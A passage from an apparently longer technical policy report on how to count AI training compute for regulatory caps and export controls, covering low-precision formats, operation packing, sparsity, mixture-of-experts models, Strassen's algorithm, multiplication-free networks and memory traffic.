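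Commercial practice was well behind in December 2025, when the Institute for Progress reviewed it. The Institute knew of no flagship model trained in FP4, and most notable models still used 16-bit formats, although FP8 was the leading choice at the frontier. OpenAI used FP4 for only part of the arithmetic in training its gpt-oss models. The rest needed more bits, so the work had to run on the chips' 8-bit circuits and gained nothing from the faster 4-bit ones. Industry experts told the Institute that it was an open question whether pure FP4 training would work at scale. Google's and Amazon's own chips, which Google and Anthropic use, didn't support 4-bit training at all. Earlier formats took three or four years to spread, according to Epoch AI data reproduced by the Institute. If FP4 follows the same course, it will be common in training by about 2029.

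Ternary training has been scaled up the least. In April 2025 Microsoft researchers released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models of its size. Those figures imply roughly 5 × 10^22 training operations. The savings come mainly when the model runs. Training also requires a high-precision copy of every parameter, which is rounded to ternary for each forward pass, because each correction is far too small to turn a 0 into a 1. Ternary weights would therefore affect a cap on running models sooner than a cap on training.

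### Recounting a 70-billion-parameter run

Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the simple formula. Suppose a developer could do all of that training at 16, 8 or 4 bits. The three units would give these totals:

| Width | Plain count | Bit-weighted count | Bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^26 |
| 8 bits | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
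| 4 bits | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

The bit-weighted totals aren't comparable with legal thresholds in FLOP. Dividing them by 16 converts them to 16-bit operations and gives 6.3, 3.2 and 1.6 × 10^24, so even the 4-bit version is above MIRI's cap of 10^24.

If MIRI's cap were bit-weighted, it would presumably be 1.6 × 10^25, which would allow a 16-bit run as large as before. A developer using 8 bits could then do 2 × 10^24 operations, and one using 4 bits could do 4 × 10^24. If DeepSeek's experience is typical, switching from 16 bits to 8 would double the permitted run with almost no loss in quality. The cap would be based on 2023 training practices, and every improvement in low-precision training would loosen it. A plain count of operations would not loosen in this way. It is also the better guide to what a run produces between 16 and 8 bits, and Nvidia's result suggests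 that the same may hold down to 4.

Miotti's draft treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which fits neither approach well. On a literal reading, a run in FP8 would hardly count. If other widths are meant to convert in proportion, the limit of 10^24 would permit 8 × 10^24 operations at 4 bits.

Bit-weighted operations are easier to measure than plain operations. An inspector who watches chips from outside can record how many there are and how long they run, but not easily the format of the numbers inside. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, calculated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024) that H100s working in FP8 at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^25 operations after about 3.5 million chip-hours. In a 16-bit format the same chips would need about 7 million hours, so an inspector who doesn't know the format can be wrong by a factor of two under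 a plain count. The format doesn't matter under a bit-weighted count, because the H100's TPP is about 15,800 either way.

On newer chips, TPP can depend on the number format. The GB300's TPP is 40,000 in FP8 and 60,000 in FP4. Its official rating is the higher figure, although hardly anyone was training in FP4 when the Institute for Progress wrote. The Institute objects that TPP makes speeds in different formats look directly comparable when for many AI tasks they aren't. It forecast that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if China bought and smuggled no American chips. The range depends on whether Blackwell chips count at their FP8 or FP4 speed. An earlier forecast in TPP gave 31 times. Anyone converting a mix of chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, also has to choose which format's speed to count.

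### Packing several small numbers into a wide one

A plain count also misses that one multiplication can do the work of two, as 3 × 7,005 showed in decimal digits. Computers can do the same in binary. Suppose two 8-bit numbers, a and b, must each be multiplied by a third, c. Each product fits in 16 bits, so the program can store a × 2^16 + b as a single number and multiply that by c. The lower 16 bits of the result are b × c, and the bits above them are a × c. With a = 200, b = 100 and c = 50, the packed number is 13,107,300 and the product is 655,365,000, which is 10,000 × 65,536 + 5,000.

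FP64, the standard 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, enough for two 16-bit products of 8-bit numbers with 10 spare bits each. One FP64 number can therefore hold two running sums of about a thousand products each before one overflows into the other. A developer could use this to do 8-bit training with one 64-bit multiply-accumulate for every two 8-bit ones, apart from some bookkeeping for negative numbers. A counter that counts each chip operation as one would report half the work.

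The H100 does about 34 trillion FP64 operations per second, so packing would take 29 times as much chip time as ordinary FP8. It might still be worthwhile under a cap. A developer who used packing to fit 2 × 10^24 operations under a limit of 10^24 would need about 8 million H100-hours at peak speed, compared with 0.28 million for ordinary FP8. At the $2 an hour that Clark assumes, packing would cost $16 million instead of about $600,000, a difference that a leading developer can afford.

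Bit weighting removes the incentive to pack several low-precision operations into one wider operation. Two 8-bit operations weigh 16 in total and the 64-bit operation that replaces them weighs 64, so packing quadruples the count. Packing would not lower the count even on a machine whose numbers were exactly as wide as it requires. Each product of two w-bit numbers needs 2w bits, so packing k products takes a number nearly 2kw bits wide, and an operation on that number weighs almost twice as much as the k separate operations.

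The repair fails if the developer can pack both factors. Put three 4-bit numbers into each of two 24-bit words, spaced 10 bits apart. With B = 2^10, one multiplication gives

(a0 + a1·B + a2·B²) × (b0 + b1·B + b2·B²) = a0·b0 + (a0·b1 + a1·b0)·B + (a0·b2 + a1·b1 + a2·b0)·B² + (a1·b2 + a2·b1)·B³ + a2·b2·B⁴

Computed separately, the five sums in this result take nine multiplications and four additions, for a bit-weighted count of 13 × 4 = 52. The packed multiplication counts as 24. With six 4-bit numbers in each factor, one 64-bit multiplication replaces 61 operations, and the bit-weighted count falls from 244 to 64. The advantage grows with word length, and it would have no limit on a theoretical machine with numbers of unlimited length.

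Sums of this pattern are called convolutions, and many image-recognition networks consist mostly of them. The matrix products in a language model can use only the middle sum, a0·b2 + a1·b1 + a2·b0, which takes five operations with a combined weight of 20, less than the packed multiplication's 24. Counting bit operations closes the gap in both cases. The packed multiplication then counts as 24 × 24 = 576, four times the 144 for the nine multiplications it replaces. The steeper weighting works here because the circuitry for long multiplication grows in proportion to the square of the width.

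Packing distorts only counts taken from the chip. The Commission's formula, 6 × P × D, uses the number of parameters (P) and tokens (D) to calculate how many operations the model's design requires, so packing doesn't change this plain count. However, somebody has to verify both figures. An inspector who can see only the chips is better off with a bit-weighted count, but would have to accept that an 8-bit run may have twice as many operations as a 16-bit run under the same cap.

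## Skipped and replaced arithmetic: sparsity, fast algorithms and table lookups

Besides packing the work of several operations into one, developers can skip operations or replace multiplications with simpler operations. The simplest case is multiplication by zero. The result is always zero, so a chip that can locate the zeros can skip those multiplications, and whoever enforces a cap has to decide whether a skipped multiplication still counts as a step.

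A performed count includes only the operations the chip carried out. A dense-equivalent count also includes the operations it skipped because of zeros. The two can differ by a factor of two or eighteen, depending on the kind of skipping.

### Zeros in the matrix

Many entries in a trained network's matrices are so close to zero that a developer can set them to exactly zero and lose little accuracy. A matrix with many zeros is sparse, and the sparsity is unstructured if the zeros can fall anywhere. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the dense-equivalent count is 33.6 million operations per token in the forward pass. If 90% of the entries are zero, the other 10% need 3.4 million operations.

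To skip the zeros, a program has to store the position of every remaining entry and fetch scattered numbers from memory, but today's chips work fastest on solid blocks. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues observed in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) that sparsity can cut the theoretical operation count by several orders of magnitude without speeding up a model nearly as much. Many programs therefore multiply by the zeros anyway, so the chip performs all 33.6 million operations, 30 million of which contribute nothing.

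When developers estimate compute from a model's design, the European Commission asks them to count "the number of operations performed", and its annex doesn't mention sparsity. Read literally, this means the same layer with the same outputs takes 3.4 million operations under one program and 33.6 million under another.

Nvidia's chips have circuits for a stricter pattern, 2-of-4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring entries in a row must be zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions and multiplies them only by the matching inputs. If the four-by-four matrix follows this pattern, its forward pass takes 16 operations instead of 32.

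The backward pass saves fewer operations. It works by column, and a matrix with two zeros in every row can still have a column with none, so it may take all 32 operations. The program also computes a correction for each entry by multiplying the inputs by g1 to g4. Neither the inputs nor g1 to g4 contain zeros that the circuits could use, so this takes another 32 operations, half of them for corrections to entries that must stay at zero. The performed count is 80, against a dense-equivalent count of 96. A pattern that also had two zeros in every column would reduce the performed count to 64.

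Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives its 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with a note that this assumes sparsity. The chip uses the same multipliers in this mode, so it still performs at most 989 trillion operations per second. The higher figure also counts the operations it skips.

US export controls use the lower figure. According to the notes to entry 3A090, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted them, the TPP of a chip that handles both sparse and dense matrices is its rating "for processing of dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)". In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved to case-by-case review of licences to sell China certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, using the same definition. The H100 is below that threshold at its dense rating of about 15,800, but would be above it at its sparse rating of 31,600.

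The hardware formula for training compute involves the same choice, which is easy to get backwards. For a run that uses 2-of-4 sparsity throughout, using the chip's dense speed gives the number of operations performed, and using its sparse speed gives the dense-equivalent number.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models skip whole blocks of parameters, called experts. A small network, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Mathematically, the unused experts are blocks of zeros in one large matrix, and the zero blocks change from token to token.

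DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. Training on one token therefore takes about

6 × (37 × 10^9) = 2.2 × 10^11 operations performed

6 × (671 × 10^9) = 4.0 × 10^12 dense-equivalent operations

Training on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reported for Llama 3, would take 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the performed count, a third of the EU's threshold, and 6.0 × 10^25 by the dense-equivalent count, six times the threshold. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24, a developer could train such a model on 4.5 trillion tokens by the performed count but on only 250 billion by the dense-equivalent count, which is very little text for a model of that size.

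The guide counts only operations on the active parameters, as would a counter on the chips, because the idle experts do no arithmetic. The router adds a little work, which the Frontier Model Forum lets developers leave out along with other small items.

There is also some evidence about which count better reflects what the model can do. Dehghani and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, and the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Ranking the models by quality for a given number of parameters gave the reverse of the order they got for a given number of operations or a given speed. The Universal Transformer looked efficient by parameters but inefficient by operations. The Switch Transformer did worse than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, but did well for its operations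 and speed.

A mixture-of-experts model is therefore not as good as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, and counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters for each token would overstate its ability. The models in the comparison are small and old by now, but the logic probably still holds. For the Universal Transformer, as for image networks, 6 × P × D undercounts the computation, because it counts a layer once even if the model applies it twelve times. Operation counts have limits too, and *The Efficiency Misnomer* warns against relying on any single measure. *The Framework Tax* (2023) reports that FLOP and MAC counts often fail to predict how efficiently a language model runs in practice.

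### Strassen's algorithm

A program can also do less arithmetic on a matrix that contains no zeros at all. A layer usually processes many tokens together, so the chip multiplies one matrix by another. Cut each matrix into four blocks:

A = [A11 A12; A21 A22] and B = [B11 B12; B21 B22]

The ordinary method finds each block of the product from two block multiplications, for example C12 = A11·B12 + A12·B22. That makes 8 multiplications and 4 additions. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7 multiplications:

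M1 = (A11 + A22)(B11 + B22)

M2 = (A21 + A22)·B11

M3 = A11·(B12 − B22)

M4 = A22·(B21 − B11)

M5 = (A11 + A12)·B22

M6 = (A21 − A11)(B11 + B12)

M7 = (A12 − A22)(B21 + B22)

The four blocks of the product are then

C11 = M1 + M4 − M5 + M7

C12 = M3 + M5

C21 = M2 + M4

C22 = M1 − M2 + M3 + M6

In C12, for instance, M3 + M5 = A11·B12 − A11·B22 + A11·B22 + A12·B22, and the two middle terms cancel.

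The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it isn't worth using on single numbers. It saves work on large blocks, because adding two n-by-n blocks takes n² operations and multiplying them takes about 2n³. The program can then apply the method to each of the seven smaller products, and again to the products inside those. Each halving of the block size multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8, so the total for n-by-n matrices falls from n³ to n^(log₂7), or about n^2.807. Mathematicians have since lowered the exponent below 2.38, but only with methods that are useless at any practical size.

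For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes 137 billion operations. Five rounds of Strassen's algorithm, down to blocks of 128, bring this to about 72 billion. Continuing down to single numbers cuts the multiplications to a fifth of the ordinary method's, but the extra additions raise the total to 97 billion. A unit that counted only multiplications would therefore give this last version the lowest count, even though it does more arithmetic than the five-round version.

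Strassen's algorithm needs extra memory and makes larger rounding errors, which matter more in short number formats, and chip designers build their circuits around the ordinary method. These are good reasons to avoid it today, but under a cap that counts operations performed, it could allow almost twice as much training, which would give a developer a reason to accept its drawbacks. Bit weighting recovers part of the difference for integers, because the sums need more digits than the original entries. After five rounds, 8-bit integers can grow to 13 bits, which brings the bit-weighted total back to about 85% of the ordinary one. Floating-point numbers stay the same width, so bit weighting does not offset the reduction in the count.

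### Networks without multiplication

Some developers design the network itself to avoid multiplying. With ternary weights, each output is the sum of some of the inputs minus the sum of others. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes a typical layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, which ordinarily takes more than 16 million multiplications per token but takes none with ternary weights.

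A program can also save additions by using lookup tables. It divides the 2,048 inputs into 512 groups of four. Four ternary weights have only 81 possible combinations, so the program computes and stores all 81 possible sums for each group in advance. To calculate one output, it looks up one stored sum per group and adds the 512 results. Larger groups would reduce the additions further, to about 3.2 million with groups of six, but would require bigger tables.

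| Method, for one token through this layer | Multiplications | Additions and subtractions | Table lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 0 |
| Ternary weights | 0 | 16.8 million | 0 |
| Ternary weights, a third of them zero and skipped | 0 | 11.2 million | 0 |
| Ternary weights, tables for groups of four | 0 | 4.3 million | 4.2 million |

If the inputs are 8-bit integers, every ternary row of the table counts as zero FLOP. The American statutes would count the integer additions, but a lookup is hardly an arithmetic operation, so their count also falls, to about an eighth of the ordinary count.

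The MatMul-Free Language Model ("MatMul" is short for "matrix multiplication") is built this way, with ternary weights and 8-bit inputs to its layers, and developers have built versions with more than a billion parameters. Ternary weights don't help with the part of attention that involves no parameters, so the model replaces attention with a gated recurrent unit, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token. The update still multiplies pairs of numbers, but only about as many pairs as the layer is wide, which means thousands instead of millions. *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model* (2025) points out that the model still has many parameters and needs considerable computation, and proposes a variant based on networks that leave some of their weights untrained.

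*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (August 2026) presents the model's newest successor, which also makes its activity sparse so that chips that act only on incoming signals have less to do. The paper describes the original as the only billion-parameter language model that has been run on such hardware. The successor replaces multiplications and also skips some of the remaining additions.

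The count can also depend entirely on the software that runs a finished model. *FairyFuse* (2026) reports that conventional programs convert ternary weights back into 16-bit numbers and multiply as usual. It presents a program that runs a model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary processors using only additions and subtractions in its main loop, and an inspection of the compiled code found no multiplication instructions there. Running the same weights can therefore take billions of floating-point multiplications per token or almost none.

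### Whether to charge for skipped work

The argument for a dense-equivalent count is that Strassen's algorithm, lookup tables and chips that skip zeros don't lower it. A developer can calculate it from the model's design before training, and two developers who train the same model on the same text get the same total. A cap needs this consistency if it is meant to limit models and not reward clever programming. The formula 6 × P × D already works this way for dense models.

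There is some evidence that a dense-equivalent count can also track ability better than a performed count. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, cite Pixelfly, which trains a network with most of its matrix entries left out from the start. Small image-recognition models trained this way kept their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, with 68% fewer parameters on average. If the arithmetic fell in proportion, a performed count would drop to about a third for an equally accurate model, while a dense-equivalent count would not change. Gupta and colleagues conclude more broadly that FLOP thresholds have no basis in outcomes. But these were small models on a single kind of task, and nobody has shown the same result for a language model near MIRI's cap.

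The obvious objection to a dense-equivalent count is that it includes arithmetic nobody performed. A developer who trains a network with 90% zeros and skips them does a tenth of the arithmetic, and a cap that counts all of it may forbid a run that took little computation. This also discourages research into training methods that need less computation. Supporters of a cap may not mind, since MIRI's agreement would restrict research on algorithms anyway, but for a threshold it is a drawback.

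A harder problem is that the dense-equivalent count has no natural limit. Looking up a word in an embedding table is equivalent to multiplying the table by a list that contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words and lists of 4,096 numbers, the dense-equivalent count is 820 million operations per lookup, and the usual count is zero. Nobody proposes counting those 820 million operations. A developer could also add a thousand experts that no token is ever routed to, which would multiply the dense-equivalent count without changing the model's behaviour. Even Pixelfly's 68% depends on having an original dense model to compare with, which a developer who designs a sparse network from scratch doesn't have.

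A cap could avoid most of these difficulties by counting the parameters that each token actually uses and assuming ordinary multiplication for all of them. DeepSeek-V3 would then count as 37 billion parameters, a word lookup would count as zero, and using ternary weights, tables or Strassen's algorithm would not lower the count. Whether to count scattered zeros is still a matter of judgement. Leaving them out treats a sparse model as a small one, which may understate it if Pixelfly's result holds at scale. Counting them is safer for a cap, provided the rules specify which matrix they belong to.

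To apply this rule, an inspector would need to see the model's design, because measurements from the chips alone would undercount computation for a developer who used lookup tables and overcount it for one who multiplied by zeros.

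## Memory traffic as a cost that operation counts miss

A count of additions and multiplications does not reflect how much time and energy memory access takes, and neither does the random-access machine model. On a real chip, fetching a number from memory usually takes far more energy than multiplying by it, and often more time. Memory traffic is therefore an obvious candidate to supplement or replace the operation count. It is the amount of data that moves between a processor and its memory or between chips. American export officials already limit how fast some chips can move data.

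### The price of fetching a number

Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, list energy costs for chips made with a 7-nanometre process. Multiplying two BF16 numbers takes 0.21 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and adding two takes 0.11, so a multiply-accumulate takes 0.32. A memory access delivers 64 bits, or four BF16 numbers, and costs much more:

| Where the numbers come from | Energy per 64-bit access | Energy per 16-bit number | Same energy in multiply-accumulates |
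|---|---|---|---|
| Small memory on the chip itself | 7.5 pJ | 1.9 pJ | 6 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM2) | 350 pJ | 88 pJ | 270 |
| Ordinary computer memory (DDR3/4) | 1,300 pJ | 325 pJ | 1,000 |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips mounted in the same package as the processor, and most AI chips use it.

The difference comes mainly from wires. To send a bit, a circuit has to charge or discharge a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip for running language models, puts this energy at 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimetre inside a memory chip. At that rate, moving a BF16 number one millimetre takes 3.2 picojoules, ten times the energy of multiplying and adding with it.

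Smaller transistors have cut the energy used for arithmetic but have done little to reduce the energy needed to move data along wires. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published the best-known comparison in 2014, for 45-nanometre chips. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives his figures as 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules for a floating-point operation and 1,300 to 2,600 for a 64-bit access to memory outside the chip. By the 7-nanometre generation, a 32-bit multiplication had fallen from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while an access to ordinary memory still took 1,300. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Horowitz's memory figures for modern chips, but they overstate the gap between arithmetic and memory access for AI chips with high-bandwidth memory. *RPU* cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a recent version of that memory, or about 220 for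 64 bits.

Memory traffic also limits speed. A chip can hold thousands of multipliers, but all the data they read from outside memory has to pass through a limited number of connections. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from outside memory. To keep its multipliers busy, a program has to do about 590 operations for every byte it reads from there.

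### The roofline model

Computer architects describe this trade-off with the roofline model:

speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the program does for each byte it reads from memory. On a graph of the program's maximum speed against I, the line rises with slope B until it reaches P, then stays flat.

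*How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025) extends the model to chips with several levels of memory, where the slowest level sets the limit, and gives a version for energy. A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed, but the energy used by each adds up. With the paper's illustrative figures of 0.5 picojoules per operation and 100 picojoules per byte accessed in outside memory, a program that does 100 operations per byte uses two thirds of the combined energy on memory. A program can therefore run at a chip's full arithmetic speed while using most of its electricity to move data.

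### Generating one token

A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, and computing each token uses all the model's parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 of the 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory on an H100. The on-chip cache holds about 50 MB, less than a thousandth of the model, so the chip has to read all the parameters from high-bandwidth memory again for every token.

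Each parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate, so the arithmetic for one token takes

140 × 10^9 operations ÷ (1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

and reading the parameters takes

70 × 10^9 bytes ÷ (3.35 × 10^12 bytes/s) ≈ 21 milliseconds

which is about 300 times as long. The roofline model gives the same answer. The program does two operations per byte, so its speed is at most 6.7 trillion operations per second, 0.3% of the chip's peak. The energy is similarly lopsided. At 3.44 picojoules per bit, reading the parameters takes 1.9 joules, while 70 billion multiply-accumulates take about 0.02 joules even at the BF16 price.

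Memory type matters as much as model size for the energy used to read a model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives a similar example of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, running on a device whose low-power memory uses about 20 picojoules per bit. Reading that model takes 2.24 joules per token, more than the model ten times its size takes on high-bandwidth memory.

When a chip serves many users at once, it reads each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token, so a single pass through the 70 GB produces 60 tokens for 60 users. If the parameters were the only data to read, about 300 users would keep the multipliers fully busy. In practice, the chip runs out of memory first, because attention requires it to keep a record of every conversation. A model built like Llama 3 70B stores about 164,000 numbers for each earlier token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes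 about 0.16 GB at 8 bits. The remaining 10 GB of memory holds about 60 such conversations. The chip then takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 GB, while the arithmetic takes 4 milliseconds. Operators who want larger batches spread the model over several chips.

A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together because they already exist. A 1,000-token prompt takes 140 trillion operations for one pass through the parameters, or 2,000 operations per byte read, so the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit. Training also processes tokens together, which is one reason training runs reach 20% to 60% of peak speed, while generating text for a single user reaches 0.3%.

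An inspector who knows only that an H100 ran for an hour therefore knows little about how much it computed. It may have done 2.4 × 10^16 operations serving one user, or up to 7.1 × 10^18 processing long prompts. For a cap on running systems, this uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty from assuming 28% or 50% utilisation in training.

Still, the example is a reason not to use traffic as the unit of a cap. Serving sixty users together instead of one after another produces the same tokens with the same 140 billion operations per token, but with about one-fiftieth of the traffic. A cap on traffic would therefore count identical output very differently depending on how users were served, and operators already have a commercial reason to serve them together.

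### The red-blue pebble game

Theorists have studied traffic as a measure of computation since 1981, when Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung published *I/O Complexity: The Red-Blue Pebble Game*. They draw a calculation as a diagram with a dot for every input and every calculated value. Arrows lead from each value to the values that depend on it. A red pebble on a dot means that the value is in fast memory, such as the memory on the chip, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. The player has M red pebbles, one for each number that fits in fast memory, and as many blue pebbles as the game requires. Every input starts with a blue pebble. The player may

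- put a red pebble on a dot that has a blue one (read a value),
- put a blue pebble on a dot that has a red one (write a value),
- put a red pebble on a dot if every dot with an arrow into it has a red pebble (calculate a value),
- remove any pebble (free some memory).

The game ends when every output has a blue pebble. The score counts reads and writes but not calculations, the opposite of a FLOP count.

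Calculating y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 from its four inputs takes three operations, two multiplications and one addition. With four red pebbles, the player reads the four inputs and writes y, for a score of 5. With three red pebbles, calculating the second product uses all of them, for w2, x2 and the product itself. The player must therefore write the first product to slow memory and read it back later, which raises the score to 7 even though the arithmetic is still three operations.

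Hong and Kung proved that multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the ordinary method takes at least on the order of n³/√M transfers, whatever order the program does the work in. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin gave a simpler proof in 2004, in which the n³ multiplications are unit cubes that fill a larger cube. Each multiplication uses one entry from each input matrix and contributes to one entry of the result. These three entries are the unit cube's shadows on three walls.

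The calculation can be divided into stretches of M transfers. In one stretch, the processor can use at most 2M entries of the first matrix, M already in its fast memory and M that it reads. The same limit applies to the second matrix and, by a similar argument, to the result. By a theorem in geometry, a solid with shadows of areas a, b and c has a volume of at most √(abc), so a stretch covers at most √(2M × 2M × 2M), or about 2.8 × M^1.5, multiplications. The whole calculation therefore needs at least about n³/(2.8 × M^1.5) stretches of M transfers each, or at least about n³/(2.8 × √M) transfers in total.

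A simple method comes within about a factor of ten of this bound. The program cuts the matrices into square blocks with b rows, small enough for three blocks to fit in fast memory. It keeps one block of the result there while it reads the pairs of blocks that contribute to it. This takes 2n³/b reads and n² writes. For matrices with 32,768 rows:

| Numbers that fit in fast memory | Arithmetic operations | Numbers moved |
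|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0 × 10^13 | 7.0 × 10^13 |
| 3.1 million | 7.0 × 10^13 | 7.0 × 10^10 |
| 50 million | 7.0 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^10 |
| 3.2 billion (all three matrices) | 7.0 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^9 |

The program does about b operations for each number it moves, where b is the number of rows in a block. This ratio also explains why training and generating text differ in memory traffic. With 8-bit numbers, blocks of about 600 rows are enough to keep an H100's multipliers busy, and three of them contain only about a million numbers. Generating text for one user means multiplying each matrix by a single vector, which uses every parameter once, so extra fast memory doesn't reduce the traffic unless it can hold the parameters.

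### Why traffic can't be a machine-independent unit

In the table, traffic varies by a factor of more than 20,000 with memory size, while the arithmetic stays the same. Two developers who train the same model on the same text would report different traffic totals if one had chips with bigger caches, and a developer could comply with a cap on traffic by buying such chips. Cryptographers have a similar difficulty deciding how to count memory when they estimate the resources needed to attack a cipher.

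Even on a single machine, the rules must specify which traffic to count. Data moves between registers and cache, between cache and high-bandwidth memory, and between chips, and each boundary has its own total. Developers can also trade traffic for arithmetic, for example by recomputing values instead of storing them. They would recompute more under a cap on traffic and store more under a cap that counted every operation.

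A treaty could instead define a reference machine with a fixed M and measure each run by the traffic it would cause on that machine. For large matrix products, that traffic would be the operation count divided by a constant, so the new unit would add almost nothing. It would be an improvement mainly for work such as table lookups, which an operation count misses because they move many numbers and do little arithmetic.

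### Bandwidth in export rules

Export rules limit bandwidth, the speed of traffic, but not the total amount of traffic. The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to include memory or connections in its 2006 computer rating, but its October 2022 rule on AI chips covered the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips with slower connections, and the Bureau dropped the criterion a year later.

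The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires exporters to get a licence to send China high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre of its area. All the stacks in production at the time exceeded that limit. The Bureau reasoned that processors can't use their full speed unless memory keeps pace, which is the roofline argument. It set the limit per square millimetre because a buyer could otherwise reach the same bandwidth with more small stacks at little extra cost. An exception covers memory below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre if the exporter meets conditions on who buys and packages it. The limit doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. The Bureau judges that memory by the processor's TPP, a bit-weighted speed rating.

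That left room for Nvidia's H20. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but it reads memory at 4 TB/s. For the single user in the example above, it would produce a token in about 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 on an H100. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to a filing by Nvidia, the requirement also covered any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government imposed this by notifying the company, without changing the published TPP limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* relayed a report that AMD's MI308 faced the same restriction. Nvidia (2025) reported an eventual charge of $4.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July the administration had signalled it might allow H20 sales.

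The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), uses both measures. Officials review a licence for China case by case, instead of presuming a denial, only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second. DRAM is the type of memory in both HBM stacks and ordinary computers. The Bureau gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies. Applicants must also report the chip's connection speed, memory capacity and peak power, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the technical specifications before export. Bandwidth is no harder to verify than TPP, because both are fixed properties of a chip that a laboratory can test on a sample.

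### One limit or several

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues for looking at several measures of compute, though it regards arithmetic speed as perhaps the best single one for now. It responds to a claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that China could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In its hypothetical example, two countries have 2 million H100-equivalents each, but one has about 1.55 million chips, many of them recent, and the other has about 7 million, mostly old or weak. The second country would spend much more time moving data, because a job that needs more chips depends more heavily on the links between them, which are slower than the chips' own memory. Eight Nvidia B200 chips, for example, can read their own memory at a combined 64 TB/s but exchange data with one another at only 14.4 TB/s. ChinaTalk doesn't measure the size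 of the effect, but the ratio of bandwidths supports its direction.

The argument is stronger for export controls than for a cap on training. Export officials want to know what a country could do with its chips, and slow memory reduces that. A cap applies to work already done or declared. If a developer completes 10^24 operations on chips with poor memory, the run takes longer and costs more, but it produces the same model that better chips would have. Adding a bandwidth limit would make the cap slower to reach and give chip designers another number to work around.

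Chips that keep the whole model in on-chip memory can avoid a limit on DRAM bandwidth. Some of Groq's chips have no DRAM and read their on-chip memory at 150 TB/s, compared with 8 TB/s for a B200. Since the January 2026 definition covers only traffic to DRAM, such a chip has a total DRAM bandwidth of zero, and only its TPP can put it over the limits. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that moving data on the Cerebras CS-3, a processor that takes up a whole silicon wafer, used much less energy than on an H100 or a Groq chip, provided the model fitted on one wafer. Cerebras's wafer holds 44 GB, so a 70-billion-parameter model would fit at 4 bits but not at 8, and switching from 8 bits to 4 would eliminate nearly all the traffic between devices.

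A cap could still require developers to report memory traffic alongside operations, as a check. In principle, an inspector could use the pebble-game bound to calculate the most ordinary matrix multiplication a chip could have done with the data it moved. But for an H100 with 50 MB of cache, that limit is about 70 times the chip's peak speed, so the peak speed on its data sheet is more informative. Traffic is more useful for telling what kind of work a chip did. Two operations per byte suggests text generation for a single user, and several hundred suggests training or long prompts, so an inspector with both numbers could tell when a declared training run didn't look like one.

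## Analog and neuromorphic hardware, where a step is hard to identify

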